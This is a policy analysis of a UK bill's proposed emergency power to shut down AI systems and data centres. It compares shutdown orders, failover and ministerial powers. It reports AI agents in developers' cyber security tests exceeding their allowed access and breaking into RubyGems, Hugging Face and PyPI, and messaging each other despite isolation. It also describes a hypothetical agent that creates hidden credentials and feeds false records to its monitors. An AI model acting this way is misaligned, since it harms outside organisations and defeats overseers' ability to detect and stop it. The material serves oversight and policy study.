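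The Bill measures a data centre's size by its "rated IT load", the electricity its computing equipment is designed to draw. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the threshold as 1 MW for most data centres, roughly the average demand of 3,000 homes. The threshold is 10 MW for a site that an organisation runs solely for its own needs. The government told the Commons committee in February that it had chosen the thresholds to catch the sites "whose disruption could have the greatest impact" (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)).

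A data centre's electrical load is only a rough guide to the impact of shutting it down. A small site that handles ambulance dispatch could matter more than a large one that stores holiday photographs. Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom, the regulator for data centres under the Bill, bring a site of any size under the rules if an incident there would significantly affect the economy or daily life. Her amendment, on UK Parliament's August list, would require Ofcom to consider the site's customers and its connections to essential services. A minister deciding whether to close a site would need the same information.

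The 2024 designation of data centres as critical infrastructure is a reason for ministers to avoid closing a whole site, because losing a critical service is dangerous. It is also a reason for them to be able to act. Sobel told MPs in June that data centres now had this status and that Britain still could not "pull the plug" if an AI took them over, according to Parallel Parliament. He had a point, because an attacker who controlled a data centre that many hospitals used could do more harm than one who controlled an unimportant building.

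### How far essential services depend on AI

An organisation can use AI every day and still manage without it. If the AI only advises staff, for example by drafting letters or marking suspicious areas on scans, they can do the work themselves, though more slowly. If the AI runs a process, for example by approving payments or adjusting equipment without a person checking each decision, the process stops or falls back on simpler rules. Most surveys count how many organisations use AI, so they don't show how many would struggle to operate without it.

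#### Finance

Some of the more detailed evidence comes from a survey of 118 financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. Three-quarters of the firms were already using AI, and another tenth planned to start within three years. The firms said 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. They rated 62% of uses as low in importance to their business and 16% as high.

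On those figures, losing AI for a day would have been a nuisance to most firms and a serious problem for a few. If a bank lost the system that scores its card payments for fraud risk, for example, it would have to let more fraud through, block more honest customers, or use cruder rules that did some of both.

The survey also found that firms relied on the same suppliers. Three companies accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named and 44% of the AI model providers. An order against one large supplier could therefore affect many banks at once, even if each had judged its own use of AI unimportant.

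#### Health

By 2025, according to NHS England, every specialist stroke centre in England had AI software that helps doctors read brain scans. A shutdown could delay some treatment decisions, and stroke patients lose brain cells while they wait. The centres would stay open, because doctors still decide on the treatment.

Family doctors mostly use AI for less urgent work. In a survey of 2,108 GPs that the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, published in December 2025, 28% said they used AI tools at work, most often to write up consultation notes. GPs could type these notes themselves. A shutdown would disrupt a surgery much more if it also took down the patient records system, which is ordinary software.

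#### Energy and government

Evidence on energy comes more from examples than from surveys. The National Energy System Operator, which balances Britain's electricity supply and demand, uses AI forecasts of solar power to help decide how much other generation to keep ready. Without them, its engineers could use older forecasting methods and keep more generation in reserve, but this would cost more.

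Automation is more extensive at "large load controllers", companies that manage the electricity going to car chargers, batteries and heat pumps. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that they can raise, lower or shift demand in response to signals from the market or the grid. They use software because nobody could adjust thousands of car chargers by hand. Some of this software probably meets the shutdown clause's broad definition of an AI system. Stopping it suddenly could disturb the grid if many devices switched on or off together.

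The National Audit Office surveyed central government departments and other public bodies in autumn 2023. Of the 87 that replied, 37% had deployed AI, typically for only one or two purposes. The figure will have risen since, because ministers have pressed departments to use more AI. The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), published in January, describes AI as already transforming healthcare and changing how public services are delivered, but this claim is too general to show which services would stop in a shutdown.

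All these surveys predate the AI agents that many organisations adopted in 2026. Dependence can also grow without any change in the software. A hospital with enough staff to read every scan can manage for a week without its AI, but it loses that ability if it cuts those posts, even if the AI still only gives advice.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was more a test of losing one product than of losing AI, because older and competing models kept running. Afterwards, the University of Surrey paper recommended including the possible loss of frontier AI in national risk registers and procurement terms, so that public bodies would plan for it.

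### Two outages

No British minister has ever closed a large data centre in an emergency, so the best evidence comes from accidents. On 19 July 2022, during a record heatwave, the cooling failed at both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a large NHS trust in London, taking down 371 older computer systems. Doctors and nurses went back to paper, and the trust had to postpone operations and appointments. It took weeks to restore everything.

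The trust had two data centres partly so that one could cover for the other, but the same heat disabled both. Recovery took a long time, and it could after a shutdown order too, because servers that stop suddenly can leave damaged databases behind and engineers have to restart systems in the right order. A booking system, for example, won't work until the patient records and staff logins are running. Hospitals could still be recovering a fortnight after a minister closed a data centre, even if the closure itself took only minutes.

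The second accident began in Virginia on 20 October 2025. Two automated programs at Amazon's cloud business were updating the record that other software uses to find an important database service. They interfered with each other and left the record empty. The database was still there, but programs could not find it, and other Amazon services that relied on it began to fail.

In Britain, customers of Lloyds and Halifax had trouble reaching their accounts, and the tax authority's website was affected. Amazon corrected the record in under three hours, but its services took about 15 hours to return to normal because of backlogs and further faults. Many British users did not know that their bank depended on computers in Virginia. If a minister closed a data centre in Slough, similarly unexpected disruption could follow, because even a complete list of the operator's customers would not show who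 depended on those customers.

Neither accident is an exact guide to a shutdown. Amazon's fault affected a service spread across many buildings, so closing one building would normally do less harm. An operator with even half an hour's warning could also save data and shut machines down in order, which the hospital's engineers had little chance to do. The ransomware attack on Synnovis, a single pathology company, gives some idea of what prolonged disruption can cost. Mondaq's article puts the public bill at an estimated £32.7 million.

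### Why backups can defeat the order

Companies that need to avoid outages keep copies of their systems at more than one site. A program called a load balancer sends each user's request to a working copy and checks every few seconds that the copies are still responding. If one site stops responding, the load balancer sends the requests to another. This is called automatic failover, and it usually happens before anyone has reacted to the outage.

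If a minister closed a building, failover would keep services running for many innocent customers. It would also keep the dangerous AI system running, because the load balancer would respond to a government order as it would to a power cut. A-Team Insight warns that an application might "degrade rather than stop", and that queued tasks could still run. If the repair agent had sent a batch of new pump settings just before the servers went off, the pumps might still receive them.

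A shutdown could therefore do the most harm to people it was not aimed at. If one data centre closed, a software company with copies of its agent in three cities would keep the agent running, but a small charity that rented its only server there would lose access to everything on it until the centre reopened.

Operators and customers could reduce this problem by turning off failover for the dangerous system before closing the site. But they would need to know which system it is and where its copies are, and if they knew that, they could often stop it directly and leave the site open. Large models are also harder to move than ordinary software because they need many specialised chips, and another site may not have enough free. A small agent that only sends requests to a model elsewhere does not need those chips, so it avoids this difficulty.

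### Four possible orders

Closing a building is only one way to stop an AI system. The table compares it with three narrower orders.

| Order | What it stops | What else it interrupts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a building | All computing inside | Every customer without a working copy elsewhere | The AI system restarts at another site |
| Stop one model | Every product that sends requests to it | Unrelated businesses that use the same model | Copies are running on servers the developer does not control |
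| Cut off one customer | That customer's use of a cloud service or model | The customer's other products and their users | The customer or its agent has an account elsewhere |
| Revoke one agent's credentials | The agent's access to particular systems | Little, unless people or other programs share the credentials | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a person or program into a system. In the Slough example, the three water companies could cancel the agent's credentials and protect their pumps without turning off any servers. But the agent got back in with passwords it had copied, so the companies would have to change every password it might have seen. Doing so might lock out their own engineers for a few hours, but that is much better than closing a building.

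If that failed, the cloud company could suspend the software company's account, which would stop the agent and everything else the software company ran there. Stopping the model would affect every business that used it, but might make sense if several companies' agents were misbehaving for the same reason.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, an American white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists such measures in order of escalation: monitoring, revoking credentials or disconnecting the system from the network, stopping the model, closing the facility, and cutting off grid electricity. Cutting off the grid comes last because it is "the least precise and costliest". It may not even work, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A British minister would do better to order the operator to turn off the servers.

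The white paper also describes an invented case in which the gentler measures fail. A medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a co-location building. The resulting agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, creates unlisted credentials for itself, and sends the firm false records so that its monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot stop the agent because it controls neither the adapted version nor the hardware.

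Even then, the whole building might not have to close. If the operator knew which racks the firm was using, it could cut the power to those and leave other customers' machines running. A minister would need to close everything only if the operator could not find the right machines, could not be trusted to turn them off, or had lost control of the building's own systems.

The clause in the Lords clearly allowed such orders against a model or the repair agent, but it did not mention credentials. Officials might have been able to revoke credentials under the clause's enforcement powers, but only where they suspected an offence. The Bill's separate national security directions, which could require a company to remove an intruder from its network, look better suited to the job.

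An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argued for the narrowest approach in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, published after the government rejected the power. The executive wrote that large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent would. That is true, but the clause did not require a minister to shut them all down. The executive also concedes that very few organisations know their own systems well enough to contain a problem quickly. If an organisation can't find and revoke an agent's credentials, officials may have only the cruder orders left.

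### What supporters could reply

Supporters had three main answers to the fear of disruption: they had limited the shutdown power to emergencies that posed a catastrophic risk, it could be used against a single AI system, and operators would have to practise using it.

The first answer is that closing a building for a day could be acceptable, even if hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments, if an AI system was about to cut off a city's water. In some emergencies, the closure would also add less harm than it seemed. If an AI system had taken control of the building, as Sobel feared, the hospitals using it could no longer trust their records anyway.

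However, the clause's definition of catastrophic risk included large-scale disruption to essential services, which closing the wrong building could also cause. A minister would have to compare two harms of the same kind, one happening and one predicted, with poor information about both. The clause could easily have included a duty to consult the affected regulators where time allowed, since energy, health and water already have them.

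Being able to target one AI system answers much of the criticism that a shutdown would affect unrelated customers, at least when officials can identify the system and reach whoever runs it. Targeting is less of a safeguard when thousands of products share a model. If the developer could not separate a dangerous group of users from others, such as hospitals, a British order against only that group could cut off everyone, as the American order against Fable did.

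UK Parliament's text of Sobel's clause included regular emergency exercises from the start. These could reveal that a backup generator restarts the servers, or that nobody on the night shift has authority to turn them off. But the clauses required exercises only to ensure that operators could receive an order safely and carry it out. They did not require operators to find out which essential services would fail after a shutdown, nor did they require hospitals and banks to take part.

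Ministers could have filled that gap in the regulations. In an exercise for the Slough case, the water companies might have run their pumps for a day without the repair agent while the operator moved its other customers to a second site. That would be expensive, and some customers would refuse to risk a real interruption for practice. Even an exercise on paper would give officials a list of customers to warn before the servers were shut down.

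## Whether a shutdown order could come in time

Before a minister could order a shutdown, someone would have to notice that an AI system was misbehaving, work out which one and where it was running, and tell the government. The minister would then have to decide that the facts met the legal test, and the operator would have to carry out the order. A delay at any stage would give the system more time to do harm.

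In the Slough example, all this might take less than a day. The water companies would see their own pump settings changing, and they would already know who had sold them the repair agent. The people who dealt with the real incidents of 2026 had much less information, and some took months.

### The incidents and their dates

In May, AI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code in the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* dates the first uploads to 5 May and reports more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the agents used the packages to collect documents that British councils had already made public.

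In July, agents in OpenAI's cyber security tests broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

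Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. It described three in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 9 September it disclosed the fourth, which happened before the others.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed, and when | How it stopped | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
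| RubyGems | 5 May | RubyGems, by 13 May | RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days; some uploads continued until 18 June | RubyGems in May, as spam; outside researchers on 11 September, as the work of OpenAI's agents |
| Hugging Face | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and attacked on 11 July | Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
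| Anthropic's first three disclosures | From April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | The test runs ended | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth disclosure | January | Anthropic, in August | The test run ended | Anthropic, on 9 September |

### Noticing the problem and tracing it

Hugging Face noticed the break-in fairly quickly. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the attack began. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they did not do so that weekend.

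Even a delay of hours mattered, because by OpenAI's account the agents went from a foothold in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to high-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off access.

Finding out whose agents they were took longer. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model was behind it, or even whether that model was open-weight. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents breaking into its internal systems. The staff linked those agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after it began and a week after it ended.

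Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and also saw internet access that the company had not allowed. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted staff, who traced the activity to a cyber security test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Detection and tracing both worked that day, and the delay came from a judgement that the problem was not serious enough to require action.

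RubyGems also noticed its attackers within days. It announced on 13 May that it had stopped them, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*. But after sign-ups reopened, agents published another 88 packages, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*.

Researchers from the non-profit Nightingale Collective linked the uploads to OpenAI's agents on 11 September, four months after the main flood and the same day as the British government's statement. OpenAI confirmed the link. RubyGems said its own investigation could not determine whether AI agents had created the packages, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

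Anthropic could at first reach only two of the victims in its first three cases, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic searched its own test runs only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The search covered about 141,000 runs but missed the January incident, which Anthropic found about seven months later, in August, while gathering records for METR. The test run involved, like the others, had lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

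Noticing and tracing therefore took between nine days and about seven months. These figures probably overstate the delay in a real catastrophe, because people would investigate a failing water supply more urgently than odd packages in a code library. They are a better guide to the delay when an AI system does its damage quietly.

### Telling the government

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, though Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that it was unclear when the FBI learned of it. Until 20 July, Hugging Face could have told officials only that an unidentified AI system had broken in. A minister could have done little with that information, because a shutdown order has to name a data centre or an AI system.

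The Bill's 24-hour deadline for a first report would help when the victim is a British organisation that the Bill covers, but not if the victim has not noticed anything, as in at least two of Anthropic's cases. The developer often has the best evidence but may have reasons to keep quiet. A Reuters report in The Standard says OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki, and that the company kept this separate incident secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

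Lord Tarassenko used the Hugging Face attack to argue for giving AISI statutory powers, according to Mondaq. If those powers had included a right to companies' safety records, AISI might have learned about the alert of 27 June. Learning about it would have saved far more time than a faster way to send orders. The incident investigation powers the government proposed in October also concern how officials find out about incidents.

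### Deciding, and carrying out the order

Nobody knows how long a minister would take to decide, and the timing could be awkward. The Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday, OpenAI's alert came on a Sunday, and its staff made the connection on Monday 20 July, the day Andy Burnham became Prime Minister. Officials might have been explaining the problem to a minister who was about to leave or had just arrived.

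Meeting the legal threshold could delay an order for longer than waiting for a minister to be available. Clement-Jones's clause allowed an order only if a compromise posed a catastrophic risk. On 27 June, when stopping the test might have prevented the attack, the agents had taken over one of OpenAI's internal services, which nobody could reasonably have called a catastrophe. Two weeks later there was much more evidence, but the agents were already inside Hugging Face. Parliament could lower the threshold so that ministers could act earlier, but this would lead to more mistaken shutdowns.

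An operator can sometimes obey a shutdown order within hours, as Anthropic did with the American order in June. Finding every copy of a model inside a research company can take longer. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, but staff did not report that they had shut down all work involving that family of unreleased models until 23 July. On 29 July they found another version still running and shut it down. OpenAI wanted to stop these models and had its own engineers looking for them, so a minister dealing with a reluctant company should expect to wait at least as long.

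### What developers can do themselves

No minister could act as fast as the central system OpenAI had by November, which could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A job is a single piece of computing work, such as a test run.

But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. On 27 June nobody would have given it, because the on-call staff thought the test could continue. If the system had been available on 19 July, it might have saved OpenAI a few hours, but by then the company's agents had already had internet access for 11 days.

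Automatic pauses could save more time because nobody has to decide first that a problem is serious. CyberScoop reported that after the attack OpenAI planned to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and to pause the work automatically if staff did not resolve them. Anthropic now has monitors that can block an agent's actions as it works, and in trials these reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in Anthropic's own incidents. Separate monitors that review the records afterwards would have missed one of those incidents.

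Automatic halts are best suited to tests and training, where all the incidents in the table began. A mistaken pause in a test wastes some of the developer's time and computing power, so the developer can set the alarm to go off easily, but a mistaken pause in a product that hospitals use could harm patients. Automatic halts depend on the developer wanting to use them, and they cannot stop a copy of a model that someone else is running.

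### Which incidents an order could have affected

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a minister could have used the clause only to close the data centre, and only if OpenAI had been running the test in Britain. A second model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available, so the clause might have covered it. But the copies in the attack were running inside OpenAI's tests, and withdrawing the public version would not have stopped them.

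If the test had been in Britain and officials had identified it by 16 July, a shutdown order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could still have stopped the agents three days before OpenAI did. The agents had moved on to OpenAI's own network after losing access to Hugging Face, and they could have targeted another company instead.

The RubyGems uploads continued for six weeks, long enough for even a slow government to act. But nobody outside OpenAI had publicly identified the source, and thousands of junk packages would not have met the test of catastrophic risk. The agents also tried to steal users' credentials, but RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded.

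The most serious damage in Anthropic's first three cases was access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, far short of a catastrophe. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a library of Python code. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour. To make any difference, a minister would have had to notice the package, decide what to do and act within that hour.

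According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the British government's AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. AISI did not need a new law to stop its own test, so the shutdown power would have added nothing in that case either.

### Whether a late order is worth having

These dates support Adam Thierer's doubt that the American government could use a kill switch immediately against a cyber intrusion. The ThoughtSpot executive who wrote for TechRadar argued that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented Anthropic's incidents or the one at RubyGems. That is right, but prevention is too strict a standard. Ministers could use the power only once something had gone wrong, and a shutdown at that point could still stop the harm from spreading.

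The critics are right about incidents like those of 2026, in which most of the time was spent noticing the problem and finding its source. The clause's compulsory secure channels, shutdown equipment and exercises would not have sped up either step. Supporters can answer that these measures were meant to reduce delay, and they would help once the government knew what to shut down. An exercise might reveal, for example, that nobody could reach the minister on a Sunday.

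The supporters' case is stronger when everyone knows which system is responsible and the harm continues for days. Even then, the water companies in the Slough example would call the software company first, and it could probably turn off the repair agent before a minister decided whether to issue an order. The order would matter if the company did not answer, had lost control of the agent, or decided, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, that there was no need to stop.

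In 2026, developers acted without an order once they understood what was happening. Anthropic stopped all its cyber security tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and OpenAI paused some of its work with frontier models immediately after the Hugging Face incident. But pausing research is easier for a company than withdrawing a product that brings in most of its revenue, and a company deciding whether to withdraw one might spend hours arguing about whether the danger was real.

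## Powers ministers already had or were taking

If a company hesitated to turn off a dangerous AI system, someone would have to order it to. TechRadar quoted Lord Clement-Jones's complaint that the security services and regulators had "no specific agile statutory mechanism" for compelling a shutdown. His complaint did not cover ministers, who have held very broad emergency powers since 2004. The Bill would also let ministers give orders on national security grounds, and 18 days before its September statement the government proposed extending those powers.

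### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has approved them. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life, illness, homelessness, and disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

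The Act does not mention AI, but its definition of an emergency depends on the damage, whatever the cause. An AI agent that threatened a region's water supply could create an emergency whether or not a person was controlling it. The agent could be running in Slough or in Virginia, because the event can take place outside the UK.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) calls the conditions for using these powers a "triple lock". An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary and urgently needed to prevent it, control it or reduce its effects. They must also be appropriate and proportionate. Because the emergency need only be about to happen, ministers could use the Act earlier than the last-resort power, which required an existing compromise.

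Under the necessity test, a measure that ministers could take under another law still counts as necessary if using that law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough. If another law would achieve the same result just as quickly, ministers would find it hard to justify emergency regulations.

The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice. If waiting for that could cause serious damage, the Prime Minister or a Secretary of State can make them alone, and the law would allow this to be done within a few hours. The minister must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. A recess would not prevent this, because the Act requires Parliament to return within five days.

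Ministers could almost certainly use emergency regulations to close a data centre. Such regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can, apart from a few things such as conscripting people or banning strikes. They can prohibit specified activities, let a minister give orders by word of mouth, and let officials take or destroy property with or without compensation. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months, compared with two years under Clement-Jones's clause, but the threat of prison matters less when officials can take over the building themselves.

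The Act is less clearly "agile". No government has used Part 2. The Cabinet Office describes it as a last resort and warns that nobody should plan on ministers using it. In an AI emergency, government lawyers would have to write the regulations from scratch, and officials would then apply them to an operator that had never rehearsed a shutdown.

The Cabinet Office adds that governments usually rely on laws written for a particular kind of emergency, such as disruption to energy or water supplies. Parliament has already scrutinised those laws, and the people who must obey them know what they contain. This is a good argument for Clement-Jones's clause, and it comes from the department that issued the September statement. The department issued that statement during its consultation on the Act, which ran from 14 July to 4 October.

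Some narrower laws could help in an AI emergency. The Electricity Act 1989 lets ministers give electricity companies specific orders to reduce the effects of a civil emergency. The Communications Act 2003 lets them require Ofcom to suspend a communications provider's service to protect public safety or national security. Parliament wrote neither law with AI in mind, so Clement-Jones was right that there was no "specific" mechanism.

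### National security directions

Ministers had said much the same. In February Kanishka Narayan told the Commons committee on the Bill that the government lacked powers to make regulated organisations act against serious cyber attacks, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* repeated the point in March. Both statements left out the Civil Contingencies Act, but they fairly described the powers ministers could expect to use in practice.

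The government's answer was Clause 43 of the Bill, which would let the Secretary of State give a national security direction to any organisation that the updated NIS Regulations cover, including large data centres and critical suppliers. The details below come from Parliament's text of the Bill as introduced.

To give a direction, the minister must consider that a security or operational compromise of a relevant network and information system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. This test is easier to meet than the last-resort clause's test of "catastrophic risk".

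A direction requires its recipient to do, or not to do, a particular thing. It can restrict the use of a product or service. It can also require the recipient to remove or disable equipment, provide information, or hire an approved security expert. Narayan told the committee that ministers could also impose requirements that are not on the list. Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, asked about an offshore wind farm fitted with kill switches that a foreign state could trigger. Narayan would not judge a specific case, but expected the power to cover that sort of situation.

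This wording is broad enough to allow an order to turn off a data centre, provided a relevant system has been compromised. As introduced, clause 43 does not expressly specify whose system that must be. The government's amendment 107, on UK Parliament's list of 4 September, would require it to be a system that the order's recipient uses or relies on for its essential work, or an associated system.

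The explanatory statement calls this a drafting amendment, but it could matter in practice. In the Slough example, the repair agent breaks into the water companies' systems while the data centre works normally. A minister could direct the water companies to lock the agent out, but might have no grounds for directing the data centre to turn the agent off. The last-resort clause avoided this problem because a compromise of any relevant system was enough to trigger it.

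#### Penalties and secrecy

Disobeying a direction would not be a crime, but a company could face a penalty of up to £17 million. Once ministers had made regulations on how to calculate turnover, the maximum would be £17 million or 10% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A company that continued to disobey could also face penalties of up to £100,000 a day.

Enforcement would be slow in an emergency. The minister would have to notify the company, give it time to respond, and issue a "confirmation decision" before asking a court for an injunction. Inspectors could enter the company's British premises to check whether it was complying, but clause 43 does not let officials turn off the equipment themselves, which the last-resort clause would have allowed.

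Ministers could also keep a direction secret by forbidding the recipient to reveal that it existed, with a penalty of up to £10 million for disclosure. The Bill requires ministers to consult the recipient first where practicable, give reasons and lay a copy before Parliament, but they could skip any of these steps on national security grounds. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, asked how MPs would know about a direction that ministers had not published. He suggested reporting it to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies. Narayan replied that general parliamentary scrutiny was the better mechanism, but did not answer Spencer's question.

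The last-resort clause was more transparent because it required a public report to Parliament within seven days. Clement-Jones also proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal against penalties and confirmation decisions, as the Lords Constitution Committee had recommended. Without that change, a company could only seek judicial review, in which a court checks whether the minister acted lawfully but does not remake the decision.

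### Vendor-related directions

On 24 August the government laid 64 amendments, mostly small changes to fit a new system for dealing with risky suppliers into the Bill. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, reported the potential ban on buying from such suppliers the next day. Five of the amendments contain most of the system:

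- **Amendment 101** would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who heads the Cabinet Office, use the Bill's national security powers as well as the Secretary of State.
- **Amendment 102** would create vendor-related directions. They could prohibit an organisation from using a supplier's goods or services, or require it to remove, disable or modify them.
- **Amendment 103** would apply these directions wherever the supplier is based and wherever it provides the service from. Ministers would normally have to consult the supplier as well as the customer.
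- **Amendment 104** would let ministers set time limits for their own decisions.
- **Amendment 105** would let ministers require organisations to submit certain purchases to the government for a decision.

Under the first of these, the minister giving a direction could be the one in charge of AISI, which Clement-Jones's clause did not ensure. The *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) said the government had not yet decided whether the culture department or the Cabinet Office would use the powers.

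The minister can issue a vendor-related direction even if no security breach has occurred, as long as they consider that using a supplier's product creates, or could create, a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The memorandum does not mention AI, but an AI model is a "service" in the ordinary sense. According to *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026), by the cyber security company NCC Group, the government was mainly worried about hostile states, though the risks could also come from defective design.

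The direction would bind the customer, not the supplier. Ministers would first have to make regulations listing the organisations that could receive a direction. They could choose organisations already covered by the NIS Regulations, others whose work they considered essential to the economy or daily life, and companies that supply something needed for essential work. A large bank or supermarket chain could qualify.

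Both Houses would normally have to approve these regulations first, but amendment 127 would let ministers add an organisation immediately in an urgent case. The regulations would then lapse after 28 days, not counting longer breaks in Parliament's sittings, unless both Houses approved them. The same procedure would apply when ministers added an organisation to those that could receive a clause 43 direction.

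The power was designed for investigations more than for emergencies. The memorandum states that ministers would not use it until the time limits for their decisions were in place. NCC Group knew of only one use of the similar powers over telecoms suppliers. In October 2022 ministers formally ordered 35 telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, which gave them more than five years.

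Mondaq quotes Lord Holmes objecting that the amendments could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing them. Later regulations would determine which purchases were covered. The government planned to start with voluntary referrals.

#### How far the powers had got

None of these new powers was in force on 11 September. Clause 43 had been in the Bill from the start, and the Commons committee left it unchanged. NCC Group expected the government to bring back revised supplier proposals in the autumn, so the August wording might not have been final.

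Miller writes in *Cyber security*, an article for LBC, that MPs debated the Bill again in late November, after the Lords had added a clause on AI agents. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the Bill as "upcoming".

NCC Group had predicted that the Bill would become law in early 2027 and the new regulations would be fully in force by 2028 or 2029. Ministers could bring individual powers into force sooner, but until they did so for clause 43, they would have to rely on older laws. The last-resort power might not have taken effect any earlier, because it was part of the same Bill and also needed regulations.

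### One electricity company

Suppose a company that runs the local electricity network in north-west England uses an American AI model to decide how to route power. The model runs in Virginia, and the company's control software carries out its instructions. One evening the instructions start cutting off whole districts. Nobody can tell whether the model is faulty or an attacker has tampered with it. The engineers could disconnect the model, but managers hesitate because they have cut the staff who used to route power by hand.

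**Emergency regulations** could forbid every electricity company in the region to act on the model's instructions. The power cuts would probably meet the definition of an emergency if they were serious enough. But the minister would struggle to show that regulations were necessary if an order under another law would work just as fast. The regulations would also apply only in the UK, so they would not stop the servers in Virginia.

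A national security direction would suit this case best, if clause 43 was in force, because the company runs an essential service and its own systems are going wrong. The minister would have to judge that the failure put national security at risk, but would not have to establish its cause. The direction could require the company to disconnect the model that evening, without consultation if there was no time for it. If that conflicted with the company's regulatory duty to maintain supplies, the minister could notify the company that the direction took priority.

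**A vendor-related direction** would have been more useful months earlier than on the evening itself, when it would add little. If AISI had found that outsiders could manipulate the model, ministers could have banned the company from buying it. They would also have had time to consult the developer and ask how the company would manage without the model.

The last-resort power would be the least useful of the four, because there is no British data centre to close and it is unclear whether a minister could have ordered an American developer to withdraw a model that runs abroad.

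The government's changes to clause 43 might allow such an order. They would let ministers list any company if essential work would be at risk of disruption without its goods or services, and the text does not require the company to be British. If the electricity company depended on the model, the minister might be able to list the model's developer under the urgent procedure and direct it to act in Virginia. The developer's own system would have to be compromised, but the Bill's definition of compromise includes anything that makes a system unreliable. A British court would still have trouble enforcing the direction against a company with little property in Britain.

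| | Speed | Who would have to act | Reach abroad | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency regulations | Possibly hours, but no minister has ever made any | Almost anyone in the UK | Can respond to an emergency abroad, but have effect only in the UK | Necessity and proportionality; approval by both Houses within seven days; 30-day limit |
| National security direction | Possibly hours, if the recipient is already covered | Essential services, large data centres and some of their suppliers | Can require a recipient to act abroad | Necessity and proportionality; consultation and a copy to Parliament, unless national security prevents it |
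| Vendor-related direction | Probably weeks or longer | Listed organisations that use the supplier's product | The supplier can be anywhere | Necessity and proportionality; a public notice, with exceptions; an annual report |
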